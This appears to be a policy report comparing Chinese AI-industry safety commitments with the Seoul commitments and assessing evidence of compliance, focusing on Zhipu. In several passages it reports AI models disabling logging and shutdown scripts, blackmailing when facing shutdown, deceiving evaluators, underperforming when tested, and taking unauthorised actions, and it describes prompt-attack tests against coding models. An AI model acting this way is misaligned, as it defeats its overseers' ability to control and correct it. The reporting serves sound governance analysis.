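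"Frontier fields" (前沿领域) is harder to interpret, and the text lists no fields or scenarios. In the July sentence, "frontier" describes the field, whereas in the Seoul text it describes the model. A two-year-old model that helps someone design a virus would probably count, while a brand-new model that writes fraudulent emails might not.

Two cases involving Heron, the invented chatbot, show the effect of the change. In the first, Heron is working as an AI agent and, without anyone misusing it, switches off the software that logs its actions because logging slows it down. Under the December wording, its maker should have examined agents for this sort of behaviour, but the July wording doesn't require that. In the second, a man with no laboratory training asks Heron how to make a nerve agent. The December wording could cover this only because "including" introduces its list of risks, which leaves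 the list open. Under the July wording, the company should assess the danger and try to prevent it.

The drafters also moved the promise to publish research. In the December version it followed the sentence on risks, so it most naturally meant that companies would publish what they learned about those risks. In the July version it is part of a sentence on building AI for good, and in the Chinese text the purpose of publishing is to help society meet its challenges. The sentence on misuse comes afterwards and includes no commitment to publish. A company could now publish a paper on detecting tumours, withhold its findings on misuse, and claim to have met Commitment VI.

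### Is the revision stronger on frontier risks?

CAICT announced that the revision had "added" content on international cooperation and on preventing frontier AI risks. The claim about frontier risks is partly right. Under the December text, a company could keep Commitment VI by studying a danger thoroughly, even if it then did nothing about it. The July text requires companies to act, and it is the first version to mention misuse of AI. But 防范, the Chinese for "prevent", means to guard against something, which describes an effort more than a result, and the text sets no test for judging that effort.

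The announcement also doesn't mention what the drafters removed. When the text appeared, Concordia AI noticed that the references to agents and embodied AI were missing, and judged that the new version puts "slightly more focus" on frontier safety without defining the risks.

The drafters probably had weapons in mind when they wrote "high-risk scenarios". At the session where CAICT released the revision, its head, Yu Xiaohui, warned that people could misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Yu is also secretary-general of the alliance, so his speech is good evidence of what the phrase was meant to include, but it would be difficult to hold a company to what he said.

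It isn't certain that the new wording binds the companies. The July text opens in the name of CnAISDA's members and has no list of signatories, though CAICT said it would work with the companies that had signed to put the framework into practice. In its January 2026 report, CAICT still counted signatures to the December 2024 commitments, which 22 companies had signed by then. It also sorted the companies' own accounts of their work under the six old headings. Concordia AI identifies the five newcomers as the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms manufacturer ZTE.

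A company could cite the July text to avoid studying its agents, or the December text to avoid work on misuse. The two versions don't conflict, so a conscientious signatory could follow both.

### Commitment VII: international cooperation

Under the new commitment, companies promise to join global discussions of AI safety and share experience and best practices in identifying, assessing and controlling risks. They also promise public science education and skills training to help close the gap between people who can use AI and people who can't.

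The English version calls this gap the "global intelligence divide". The Chinese has only 智能鸿沟, "intelligence divide", so under that wording a company could keep this part of the promise by working only within China, for example by running courses for pensioners in Shenzhen. The preamble has a similar difference, with "the international community" in English as the group whose trust is to be earned, and 社会信任, the trust of society, in Chinese. The drafters seem to have adjusted the English for foreign readers.

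The alliance's Commitment VII is easy to keep because it only requires companies to take part in a global dialogue. Sending an engineer to speak on a panel abroad would count. The UK government's Seoul text has no separate commitment on cooperation, but under Paragraph V companies "contribute to and take into account" best practice, international standards and the science of AI risk. A Seoul signatory should therefore change its methods when researchers elsewhere find better ones, which Commitment VII does not require.

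The Global AI Governance Action Plan, released at the same conference that weekend, contained more ambitious ideas. Concordia AI reports that it proposed shared platforms for safety tests that countries would mutually recognise, and a global framework for sharing information about threats. The companies' commitments include neither proposal, though either could have become a duty for companies, for example to let a foreign institute repeat their tests or to warn other developers about a new way of defeating safeguards.

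### Twelve harms in three texts

In the next table, a harm counts as named if the text mentions it explicitly, and as implied if a clause refers to a category of harms that would normally include it. General duties to assess "risks" don't count, since they could cover anything.

| Harm | Seoul commitments | December 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Implied ("severe risks") | Absent | Implied (misuse in "high-risk scenarios") |
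| Cyberattack with the model's help | Implied ("severe risks") | Absent | Implied (misuse) |
| Loss of control | Implied ("severe risks") | Implied ("uncontrollable elements") | Absent |
| Deception by the model | Implied ("severe risks") | Implied, weakly ("uncontrollable elements") | Absent |
| Bias | Implied ("societal risks") | Named | Absent |
| Privacy | Absent | Named | Named |
| Data poisoning | Absent | Named | Named |
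| Misinformation that people spread | Implied (marking of AI content; "societal risks") | Absent | Absent |
| Forbidden political content | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Self-harm | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Job loss | Implied ("societal risks") | Absent | Absent |
| Military use | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The Seoul text names none of the twelve harms. It implies seven, four of them through the words "severe risks" and the rest mainly through a promise to prioritise research on "societal risks". A Seoul signatory that never tested whether its models could help with biological weapons would struggle to defend itself, because almost everyone who works on AI safety regards them as a severe risk. But it could still dispute whether the text covers any particular harm, and under the text the company's own thresholds would settle the dispute.

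Between December and July, the alliance text added two harms by implication and dropped three, one of which it had named. Loss of control is the hardest to classify. The new heading's promise to prevent "risks in frontier fields" is broad enough to include it, but the only sentence on risk under that heading is about misuse, and a system can escape control without anyone misusing it.

Both versions of the alliance text deal at length with cyberattacks on a company's data and servers, but neither explicitly mentions people using the company's model to attack a third party, though the term "abuse" may cover this.

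### What Chinese officials had already named

The AI Safety Governance Framework shows that people in Beijing were thinking about weapons or loss of control in 2024, though the table might suggest they weren't. TC260 prepares the framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration and has issued a new version each September since 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first version as a "declaration" and the second as more of an instruction manual.

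TC260 released version 1.0 on 9 September 2024, 15 weeks before the companies endorsed the alliance text. The document's list of risks includes eight of the twelve harms in the table. It warns that AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to design, make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Its remedies include keeping sensitive material about such weapons out of training data and tracing what people use a system for. It also covers AI-assisted cyberattacks and the possibility that AI will one day acquire outside resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. The list includes bias, privacy, data poisoning and fake news, and it treats political content as a threat to "ideological security". It mentions jobs only in a passing remark about changing views of employment.

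Version 2.0, which TC260 published seven weeks after the alliance's revision, filled that gap. Sheehan and Singer point out that it predicts a significant fall in demand for traditional labour. It also warns that open models will make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, and that terrorists might get weapons knowledge from systems that look up documents before answering. For loss of control, it suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" in extreme situations. The acknowledgments include Alibaba and Huawei, so at least two alliance signatories contributed to an official document that names weapons missing from their own pledge.

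TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026) has separate sections on agents and embodied AI, the two technologies the alliance's drafters had deleted. The section on agents covers stolen credentials, misunderstood goals, poisoned tools and corrupted memories. The section on embodied AI covers robots that misread their surroundings or injure people, users who become emotionally dependent on machines, and faults that spread through a group of robots and cause a chain of accidents.

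Version 3.0 also says that a model trying to finish a task may take permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, hide its capabilities and refuse a user's instructions. A box of examples describes models that edited or disabled the script meant to shut them down, and others that deliberately did worse once they recognised that they were being tested. The document also warns that an agent with a legitimate task could form an intention to attack a computer system and carry out the attack by itself.

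MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects official statements of this kind. MIRI, an American non-profit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, highlights the framework's concern about "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help build better ones faster than people can follow. It also quotes China's ambassador to the United Nations, who told the Security Council in July 2023, 17 months before the alliance text, that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

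None of this binds a company. In a television interview republished in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the interviewer described the framework as guidance rather than compulsory law. Wen Yuheng, a scholar of AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, replied that regulators can still use it as a ruler to measure companies by. Naming a danger in guidance is much easier than promising to act on it. The framework shows that officials and experts knew of these harms, but not how much they would have asked companies to give up to prevent them.

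### Why leave a harm out?

The drafters almost certainly knew about most of these harms, so they must have had reasons for leaving them out, though no single reason explains all twelve omissions. They may have thought that another law already covered a harm, that it was outside their remit, that general wording would attract more signatures, or that the harm wasn't a priority.

One possible explanation for the omissions is that other rules already cover these harms. This explanation fits political content best. Sheehan and Singer write that control over politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, and the official standard for generative AI includes it among 31 risks to test for, so a voluntary promise would have added nothing. The same standard covers discrimination, which may be why the drafters felt able to drop bias in July 2025. Chinese rules on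 labelling AI content deal with part of the misinformation problem. On self-harm, CAICT's 2026 report describes a lawsuit in which an American couple accused ChatGPT of encouraging their 16-year-old son's suicide, and it lists draft Chinese rules on AI companions, but the lawsuit and the draft rules both came after the alliance text.

However, the drafters did not systematically avoid subjects the law already covered. In its 2024 framework, TC260 reminded developers to comply with existing rules on personal information, and three months later the alliance devoted much of Commitment III to protecting that information. More importantly, the explanation fails for the gravest harms. Chinese law no doubt forbids people to make nerve gas, but that ban doesn't require an AI company to find out whether its model could help someone make it. The official documents that discuss loss of control are mostly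 guidance. If the drafters had wanted to fill gaps in the law, they would have started with these two subjects.

The drafters had a narrow remit. CAICT answers to the industry ministry, and the alliance text seems to have been written with factories, hospitals and banks in mind. In its 2026 report, CAICT writes that global attention has moved from broad, large-scale risks to the security problems that hold back the use of AI in industry. It adds that industry can't deal with job losses or emotional dependence alone. That limit is a sensible reason to leave job losses out of a pledge by companies, although Commitment VII's promise of skills training might help some workers a little.

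Military use probably belongs here too. It is mainly a matter for governments. MIRI notes that Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in November 2024, a month before the alliance text, that AI should not control nuclear weapons. In Seoul, likewise, the companies promised to manage the risks of their models, not to advise states on warfare.

Separate pledges for separate subjects are also common in China. 新浪网's *《智能体个人信息保护自律公约》发布 31家企业共促AI生态规范* (2026) describes a voluntary pact on how agents handle personal data, which Tencent, Baidu, Meituan and 28 other companies signed in July 2026. Chinese industry pledges thus cover agents again, but only for privacy.

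But a narrow remit can't explain why weapons and control are missing. The alliance's 2019 draft pledge included human control, and a commitment on "frontier safety research" is an obvious place for both subjects. Yu's speech shows that he, as head of CAICT, considered weapons a proper subject for the event where he released the revision.

The Seoul hosts may have chosen general wording to win signatures, since they needed companies from several continents to agree on one page of text. The governments' statement at the summit named chemical and biological weapons, so the hosts clearly didn't consider those terms off limits. They may have feared long negotiations over which harms to list, or expected a list to go out of date. A general phrase also covers dangers nobody has thought of yet.

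There is good evidence, though, that companies will sign more specific promises. The 2023 pledge to the White House named biology and cybersecurity. In September 2026 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business signed another voluntary accord at the White House. China National Radio reported in *多家美科技企业签署人工智能安全自律协议* (2026) that the accord requires them to monitor their models' capabilities and risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. All of these companies had also accepted the Seoul text, SpaceX through xAI, which it has since absorbed. The comparison is imperfect because the 2026 request came from a president with power over all six companies, and by then models had become so capable at hacking that it would have been odd to leave out cybersecurity.

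The alliance's signatories also accepted some specific wording. They promised to encrypt data, run penetration tests and deal with poisoned training data, all of which a well-run technology company would do anyway. But a promise to test whether models could help with biological weapons would have required specialists whom most of the 17 companies did not employ, and the results might have been awkward for a company that publishes its weights. CAICT's 2026 report adds another difficulty, that the probability of somebody using AI for biological or chemical weapons is hard to calculate. So general wording may have helped to win signatures in China, but mainly where specific wording would have burdened the companies.

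**The harm wasn't a priority.** For loss of control, this is the most convincing explanation, because CAICT rates the risk medium to low. CAICT takes the early signs seriously. Its 2026 report mentions a safety test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, facing shutdown, resorted to blackmail in 84 per cent of runs, and research suggesting that some models behave better when they notice they are being tested. But the report places the most serious dangers, from AI that exceeds human intelligence, in the distant future.

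Low priority is a weaker explanation for the omission of weapons. The drafters cared enough about misuse to add it to the text in July 2025, and their most senior official talked about weapons the same afternoon, yet the text doesn't mention them. The drafters most likely chose the vaguer "high-risk scenarios" to protect the companies, because a pledge that named biological weapons would have prompted questions about what each company had done to test for them.

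The timing also matters, because the drafters removed the reference to agents just as agents were becoming important. CAICT's 2026 report treats the move from answering questions to carrying out tasks as one of the main technical changes of 2025, and warns that attackers can take over agents through flaws in the tools they use. Low priority therefore can't explain the deletion. The drafters may have thought that a general reference to frontier fields would stay relevant longer than a list of products, but they could then have dropped only the examples and kept "uncontrollable elements", which applies to any product.

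## Checking whether the promises were kept

Most of what the companies promised to do, such as testing models, encrypting data and managing risk, happens out of public view. One exception is Zhipu's promise in Seoul to publish a safety framework by the February 2025 Paris summit, which anyone can easily check by looking for the document.

### Zhipu's missing safety framework

Zhipu says it did publish a safety framework. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute sent AI companies a questionnaire that asked about progress on their frameworks. Zhipu could have chosen "No official Safety Framework published (yet)", but it chose the option for a published framework that it was still putting into practice. In November 2025 a table from the institute gave Zhipu the same status in almost the same words.

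Eight months later, the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index listed Zhipu, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral as the four companies with no public framework.

The November table probably just repeated Zhipu's answer. It cites the questionnaire as its source for Anthropic and xAI, and it gives no document title or date for Zhipu, whereas the July 2026 index gives both for the five companies that have frameworks. A November 2025 study of China's preparedness for AI emergencies also found no framework from Zhipu or the other two Chinese signatories, and Elmgren and colleagues wrote in the same year that none of the three had fulfilled the Seoul commitments.

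Zhipu therefore almost certainly missed the deadline, and it still had no public framework 16 months later. It isn't clear why the company answered as it did. It may have been thinking of an internal document or of the alliance commitments it signed in December 2024, but neither would satisfy the Seoul promise.

The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. Since then, the closest Zhipu has come to issuing a framework is the non-binding guidance on open-weight models that it wrote with Concordia AI in November. Zhipu could still keep its promise, though very late, by adopting the guidance for its own models and publishing the thresholds it will use.

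Mistral, a French signatory, also missed the deadline and still had no framework by June 2026. Elmgren and colleagues call compliance with the Seoul commitments "patchy" worldwide.

### What else Zhipu told the institute

The 2025 questionnaire is still worth reading because Zhipu answered questions that Chinese companies seldom discuss in public. The table compares Zhipu's answers with those of two American companies that also signed in Seoul.

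| Question | Zhipu | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did you train the model for dangerous tasks before release, to see how good it could get? | Yes, in five areas | No | No |
| Must you tell outside authorities if a model exceeds your own limit on risk? | Yes, regulators only | No written policy | No written policy |
| Do you have a plan for keeping artificial general intelligence safe and under control? | Yes, unpublished | Yes, internally | No, but working on it |
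| Which of five emergency measures do you have? | Four | Described its own arrangements | Two |
| Who works on technical safety? | Confidential | "Multiple teams" | Four people |

The answer on dangerous tasks is the most surprising. In this kind of test, a developer trains its model to be good at something harmful, such as designing a pathogen, and measures the result. Tse and colleagues want this kind of test for open-weight models. Zhipu said it had covered biology, chemistry, hacking, persuasion and "political". OpenAI replied that it had tested versions of its models trained only to be helpful, which it considered enough for models whose weights it keeps private.

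If Zhipu's answer is accurate, the company went well beyond what the alliance text requires. The answer is also relevant to the dispute between Singer and Colville over what Chinese companies mean by red-teaming. Zhipu listed biology, chemistry, hacking and persuasion, which are standard subjects for Western red teams, and this supports Singer. But Zhipu also added "political", which was not one of the questionnaire's options, and did not select the option for deception and autonomy. That fits Colville's view that politics ranks high among the risks Chinese companies look for.

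Zhipu's answer about testing deserves some caution because the questionnaire had no question about results, and nobody else could confirm Zhipu's earlier answer about its framework.

In its answer about notifying regulators, Zhipu said that it had a written policy for models that exceed the "unacceptable-risk" threshold in its own safety framework. It presumably had such a threshold, because nothing could trigger the policy without one. If so, it could have published the threshold, as it had promised in Seoul.

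Zhipu said that in an emergency it could return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, and could quickly restrict what a model does. It also reported having a written emergency plan with a named commander and a round-the-clock rota, as well as 24-hour contacts with government agencies. The only emergency measure it did not claim was a full live drill in the past year. These arrangements would do much to keep the alliance promise on emergency procedures, but they would be much less useful for open weights, which Zhipu can't recall.

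Zhipu declined to describe its safety teams, calling the matter confidential. That answer fits badly with three of the alliance's promises: to set up a specialist team, to name a leader and to disclose "governance measures". Zhipu may have given the details to CAICT, which had asked signatories for the structure of their teams by March 2025. Zhipu gave a fuller reason for keeping its plan for artificial general intelligence private, saying its models had not reached that level yet. But such a plan is most useful before models reach that level, and outsiders can't suggest improvements to a plan they haven't seen.

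### Zhipu's grades

For the July 2026 index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They gave Zhipu a D-, down from a D in the previous edition.

| | Anthropic | Zhipu | Alibaba | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | F | F | F | F |
| Current harms | B- | C- | C- | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | D- | D- | F | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | F | F | F | F |
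| Governance and accountability | B | F | D- | F | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | D | D | D- | D- |
| **Overall** | **C+** | **D-** | **D-** | **F** | **F** |
| **Score (maximum 4.3)** | **2.66** | **0.88** | **0.87** | **0.47** | **0.33** |

Anthropic scored highest of the nine companies and Mistral lowest. Zhipu came fifth, ahead of Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to answer the 2026 questionnaire, and the Future of Life Institute describes it as more transparent than its Chinese peers. But the institute attributes Zhipu's rating largely to Chinese regulation rather than the company's own initiative. The reviewers said that leaving the most serious risks to government guidance amounted to "complete passivity".

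Signing the Seoul commitments seems to have made little difference to the grades. Alibaba didn't sign them, yet it scored only 0.01 points lower than Zhipu. Mistral and xAI signed, and both received failing grades.

Zhipu has no safety framework but still received a D- in that category. The reviewers gave some credit for signing the alliance text, although one of them dismissed such commitments as "generic". They gave a little more because Zhipu and Alibaba have dedicated safety teams.

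The grades have limits, most of which the institute acknowledges. It works mainly from public information, so it often can't tell a company that does little from one that publishes little. It can't verify what companies say about themselves and has to assume that official reports are true. Reviewers decide for themselves how to weight each indicator, and some don't grade every area. Zhipu's F for risk assessment therefore shows that the company had published almost nothing the reviewers could assess, but the tests it described in 2025 may still have taken place.

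The index is also out of date on Zhipu's recent models. The company released GLM-5.2 thirteen days after the institute stopped collecting evidence. Two months after that release, it held back GLM-5.3's weights for safety testing. Holding them back might have improved Zhipu's grade, but not by much without published test results.

### The Western companies' weaker pledges

Most of Zhipu's American co-signatories published their frameworks. But according to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all since weakened or dropped their frameworks' pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to the limits they had set.

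Anthropic had promised to pause regardless of what its rivals did. Under its current policy, it will only consider pausing, and the decision depends partly on what competitors are doing. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently. The reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. One reviewer argued that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

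The Seoul text allows companies to revise their approach openly, but they promised to hold back a model that is too risky, with no exception for what competitors do. Making a pause depend on rivals' actions is hard to reconcile with that promise.

Outsiders could catch these retreats by comparing the old and new versions. They can't do this with Zhipu because it has published no framework. Zhipu may have kept strict internal limits since 2024, relaxed them several times or never set any, and the public evidence would look the same. A company that publishes nothing avoids some of the criticism that other companies face when they publish a promise and later weaken it. This is a good reason to treat the missing framework as a serious failure rather than a minor delay.

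### What companies reported to CAICT

The main evidence on the alliance commitments comes from CAICT, which drafted them. In its January 2026 report, CAICT writes that 18 companies disclosed in July 2025 how they were carrying out the six commitments. The report lists 43 "typical practices" from these disclosures, on subjects including safety team structure, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response.

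By January, 22 companies had signed. CAICT's report does not name the 18 companies that made disclosures in that round. If all 18 were signatories, as seems likely, at least four signatories had disclosed nothing.

The 43 practices also don't give a full account of each company. If all eighteen companies had described one practice under each of the six commitments, there would have been 108. CAICT must have received fewer than that, or chosen some practices and merged others. Concordia AI looked at the website where CAICT and the alliance published the practices, and found brief, "relatively generic" summaries that gave no detailed view of any single company. A reader could learn from such a summary that signatories red-team their models, but not whether Tencent does it well or what DeepSeek found.

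CAICT's report is more informative where it mentions individual companies. China Mobile has issued internal guidelines on AI security risks. Tencent and Alibaba have set up bodies to govern AI safety, and a Tencent laboratory has built a tool that scans 30 kinds of AI software component for flaws. These examples suggest some signatories have done at least part of what they promised on organisation and infrastructure.

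There is less to report on risk limits. CAICT recommends that companies decide in advance how much risk they will accept. For ordinary risks, it cites Alibaba, which has set out compliance points on personal information, content, model security and intellectual property. For frontier risks, it cites OpenAI. If a Chinese signatory had given CAICT a baseline for biological weapons or hacking, CAICT would probably have cited it here.

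CAICT has not said that it checked the disclosures. In July 2025 it announced that its next steps with the signatories would include "testing and verification" (测试验证), according to a statement reprinted by the security news site Secrss (2025). In its report six months later, CAICT still described verification as future work. It suggested trials in controlled settings and cooperation with third parties, partly to make sure that companies' disclosures are true.

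### Did DeepSeek drop out?

Accounts differ on whether DeepSeek signed the July 2025 commitments. Elmgren and colleagues write that it was "conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments", but the Future of Life Institute's grading sheet lists DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba as having "signed on to" the July 2025 framework. DeepSeek's absence would matter because it was then China's best-known AI company and had signed the first text only seven months earlier.

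The framework supports neither account. According to the statement reprinted by Secrss, representatives of CAICT, Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab and another state research institute presented it in Shanghai. The framework lists no company signatories, so DeepSeek could not have been left off.

The institute's grading sheet seems to mix up the two texts. In one place it describes a commitment the three companies signed in 2024, but quotes the sentence on misuse that the drafters added in 2025.

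The five companies that joined in 2025 may have added to the confusion, but they signed the same December text as the original 17, which still include DeepSeek.

DeepSeek was probably among the 18 companies that disclosed their practices, since most signatories took part, but CAICT's report doesn't settle the question. There is no good evidence that DeepSeek withdrew from anything.

### Fifteen models, mostly unnamed

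CAICT has better evidence on the models themselves. In July 2025 it published safety evaluations of 15 models from three signatories: nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four of Zhipu's GLM models and two from DeepSeek. ChinAI gives the results:

| Risk level | Models |
|---|---|
| Controllable | 1 |
| Low | 3 |
| Medium | 9 |
| High | 2 |

The evaluations covered the safety of models that write computer code. For such tests, CAICT says in its 2026 report, it takes fragments of code from real open-source projects, turns them into risky examples and uses various tricks to get a model to follow malicious instructions. The test set has more than 15,000 items, covering nine programming languages and 13 attack methods.

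Eleven of the 15 models were in the medium or high category, a poor result for three companies that had promised to test their models for safety. ChinAI notes that CAICT anonymised most of its reported results, but since only four models did better than medium, at least five of Alibaba's nine must have been medium or high. All or none of Zhipu's four could have been among the better ones.

Even if the results included names, a bad result would not prove that a company broke its promise, because the alliance text requires testing but not a particular score. Some of the models may also have come out before the companies signed.

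CAICT did name DeepSeek's R1 in another test, conducted with Ant Group. In 6 per cent of cases, the reasoning the model wrote out before answering fell into sensitive categories. CAICT also reported that harmful output from one Chinese reasoning model, which it did not name, rose by 200 per cent when testers tried to provoke such output.

CAICT announced another round of evaluations for June and July 2026 and said it would then issue certificates and publicise the results. Companies register for these tests themselves, so a firm that expects to do badly can stay away.

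The South China Morning Post reported in 2025, citing an unnamed source, that DeepSeek had evaluated its models internally for frontier risks. If so, DeepSeek did something the December text barely calls for. But without published results, outsiders can't tell how demanding the tests were or whether they affected a release.

### When a regulator names companies

China's internet regulator has been more willing than CAICT to name companies. A digest by the law firm Merits & Tree reproduces a July 2026 notice on the first phase of a campaign against abuses of AI. According to the notice, the authorities had taken action against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, for problems including unregistered models, weak content filters, poisoned data and missing labels.

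The notice also reports improvements by several alliance signatories. DeepSeek had added anomaly-detection algorithms to its data collection and preparation. Zhipu had built a moderation model that handles multiple media, such as text and images. MiniMax was identifying and blocking attempts to use AI to write viruses and phishing software.

DeepSeek's measure closely matches the alliance promise to detect data poisoning, and MiniMax's matches the promise on misuse in the July 2025 text. This is some of the most specific evidence that signatories are doing what they promised, but it is much weaker evidence that the promise is the reason. The companies were responding to a campaign by a regulator that can shut down their products, and would probably have taken the same steps without the pledge. The notice also has no information on how well the measures work.

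### How much each kind of evidence can prove

The sources so far differ greatly in strength. The table ranks them from strongest to weakest, though the order depends somewhat on the promise.

| Evidence | What it can prove | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Published document | That a company disclosed a limit, a rule or a result by a certain date | That the company follows it |
| Outside test of a model | How the model behaves and how well its safeguards hold | What the company tested or decided before release |
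| Report by the alliance's secretariat | That companies sent in accounts of their work | That the accounts are true, or which company did what |
| A company's own answer | What the company was prepared to say | That it is true |

A published framework would show that Zhipu kept its promise to publish one. Publication is much weaker evidence that a company kept a promise to test its models, because the company can describe an excellent procedure and then skip it when a launch is late.

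Chinese models are unusually easy for outsiders to test because so many have open weights, which testers can download without the company's permission. The American government's CAISI tested GLM-5.2 this way. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concluded that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and described its performance on safeguards and security as "mixed". It rated the model's hacking skills level with those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was only four months older.

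Every tester has some stake in the results. CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China over AI, CAICT wants its own pledge to succeed, and Concordia AI has written guidance with Zhipu. This matters less when testers publish their methods and name the model, because others can then repeat the work. Outsiders can settle a dispute over CAISI's results by rerunning the tests, but they can't do this for CAICT's two high-risk models because they don't know which models they were.

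CAICT is best placed to ask companies for the dated internal records that would show whether they tested a model before release and acted on the results.

### Shanghai, one year later

The World AI Conference returned to Shanghai in July 2026, and this time Xi Jinping spoke, warning about loss of control over AI. DigiChina notes that he had given a similar warning about future technologies in general at a Politburo study session in January. It also cautions that the speech doesn't make clear whether China's leaders are worried about models that pursue the wrong goals, as many AI safety researchers are.

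The companies seem to have changed less. In its account of the conference, Asia Society found that Chinese AI developers generally treat safety as compliance with rules, which fits the Future of Life Institute reviewers' complaint about passivity. This attitude would also explain why Zhipu missed a deadline set by foreign governments, while signatories of the alliance text sent their accounts to CAICT. There have since been some signs of change, such as a new safety department at ByteDance, which Concordia AI reported in October.

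Concordia AI launched a new version of its risk-monitoring platform at the conference on 19 July, which was the most useful development for checking the promises. The platform tests leading models independently of their developers. In August Concordia reported that its measures of risk had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. In May it had found that safeguards against misuse were improving, but safety against loss of control was not. If Concordia keeps testing successive models from the same companies, outsiders can see whether a signatory's safeguards are improving, whatever the company reports to CAICT.

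Some Chinese experts want more of this. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) begins with a report by Britain's AI Security Institute, which found 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during controlled hacking tests. The institute named Anthropic and OpenAI as the companies whose models the agents ran on. Dong works at Tsinghua University, where CnAISDA has its address. CnAISDA presents itself as China's counterpart to the British institute, but according to Elmgren and colleagues, in 2025 it had no dedicated staff or budget and was not yet set up to test models.
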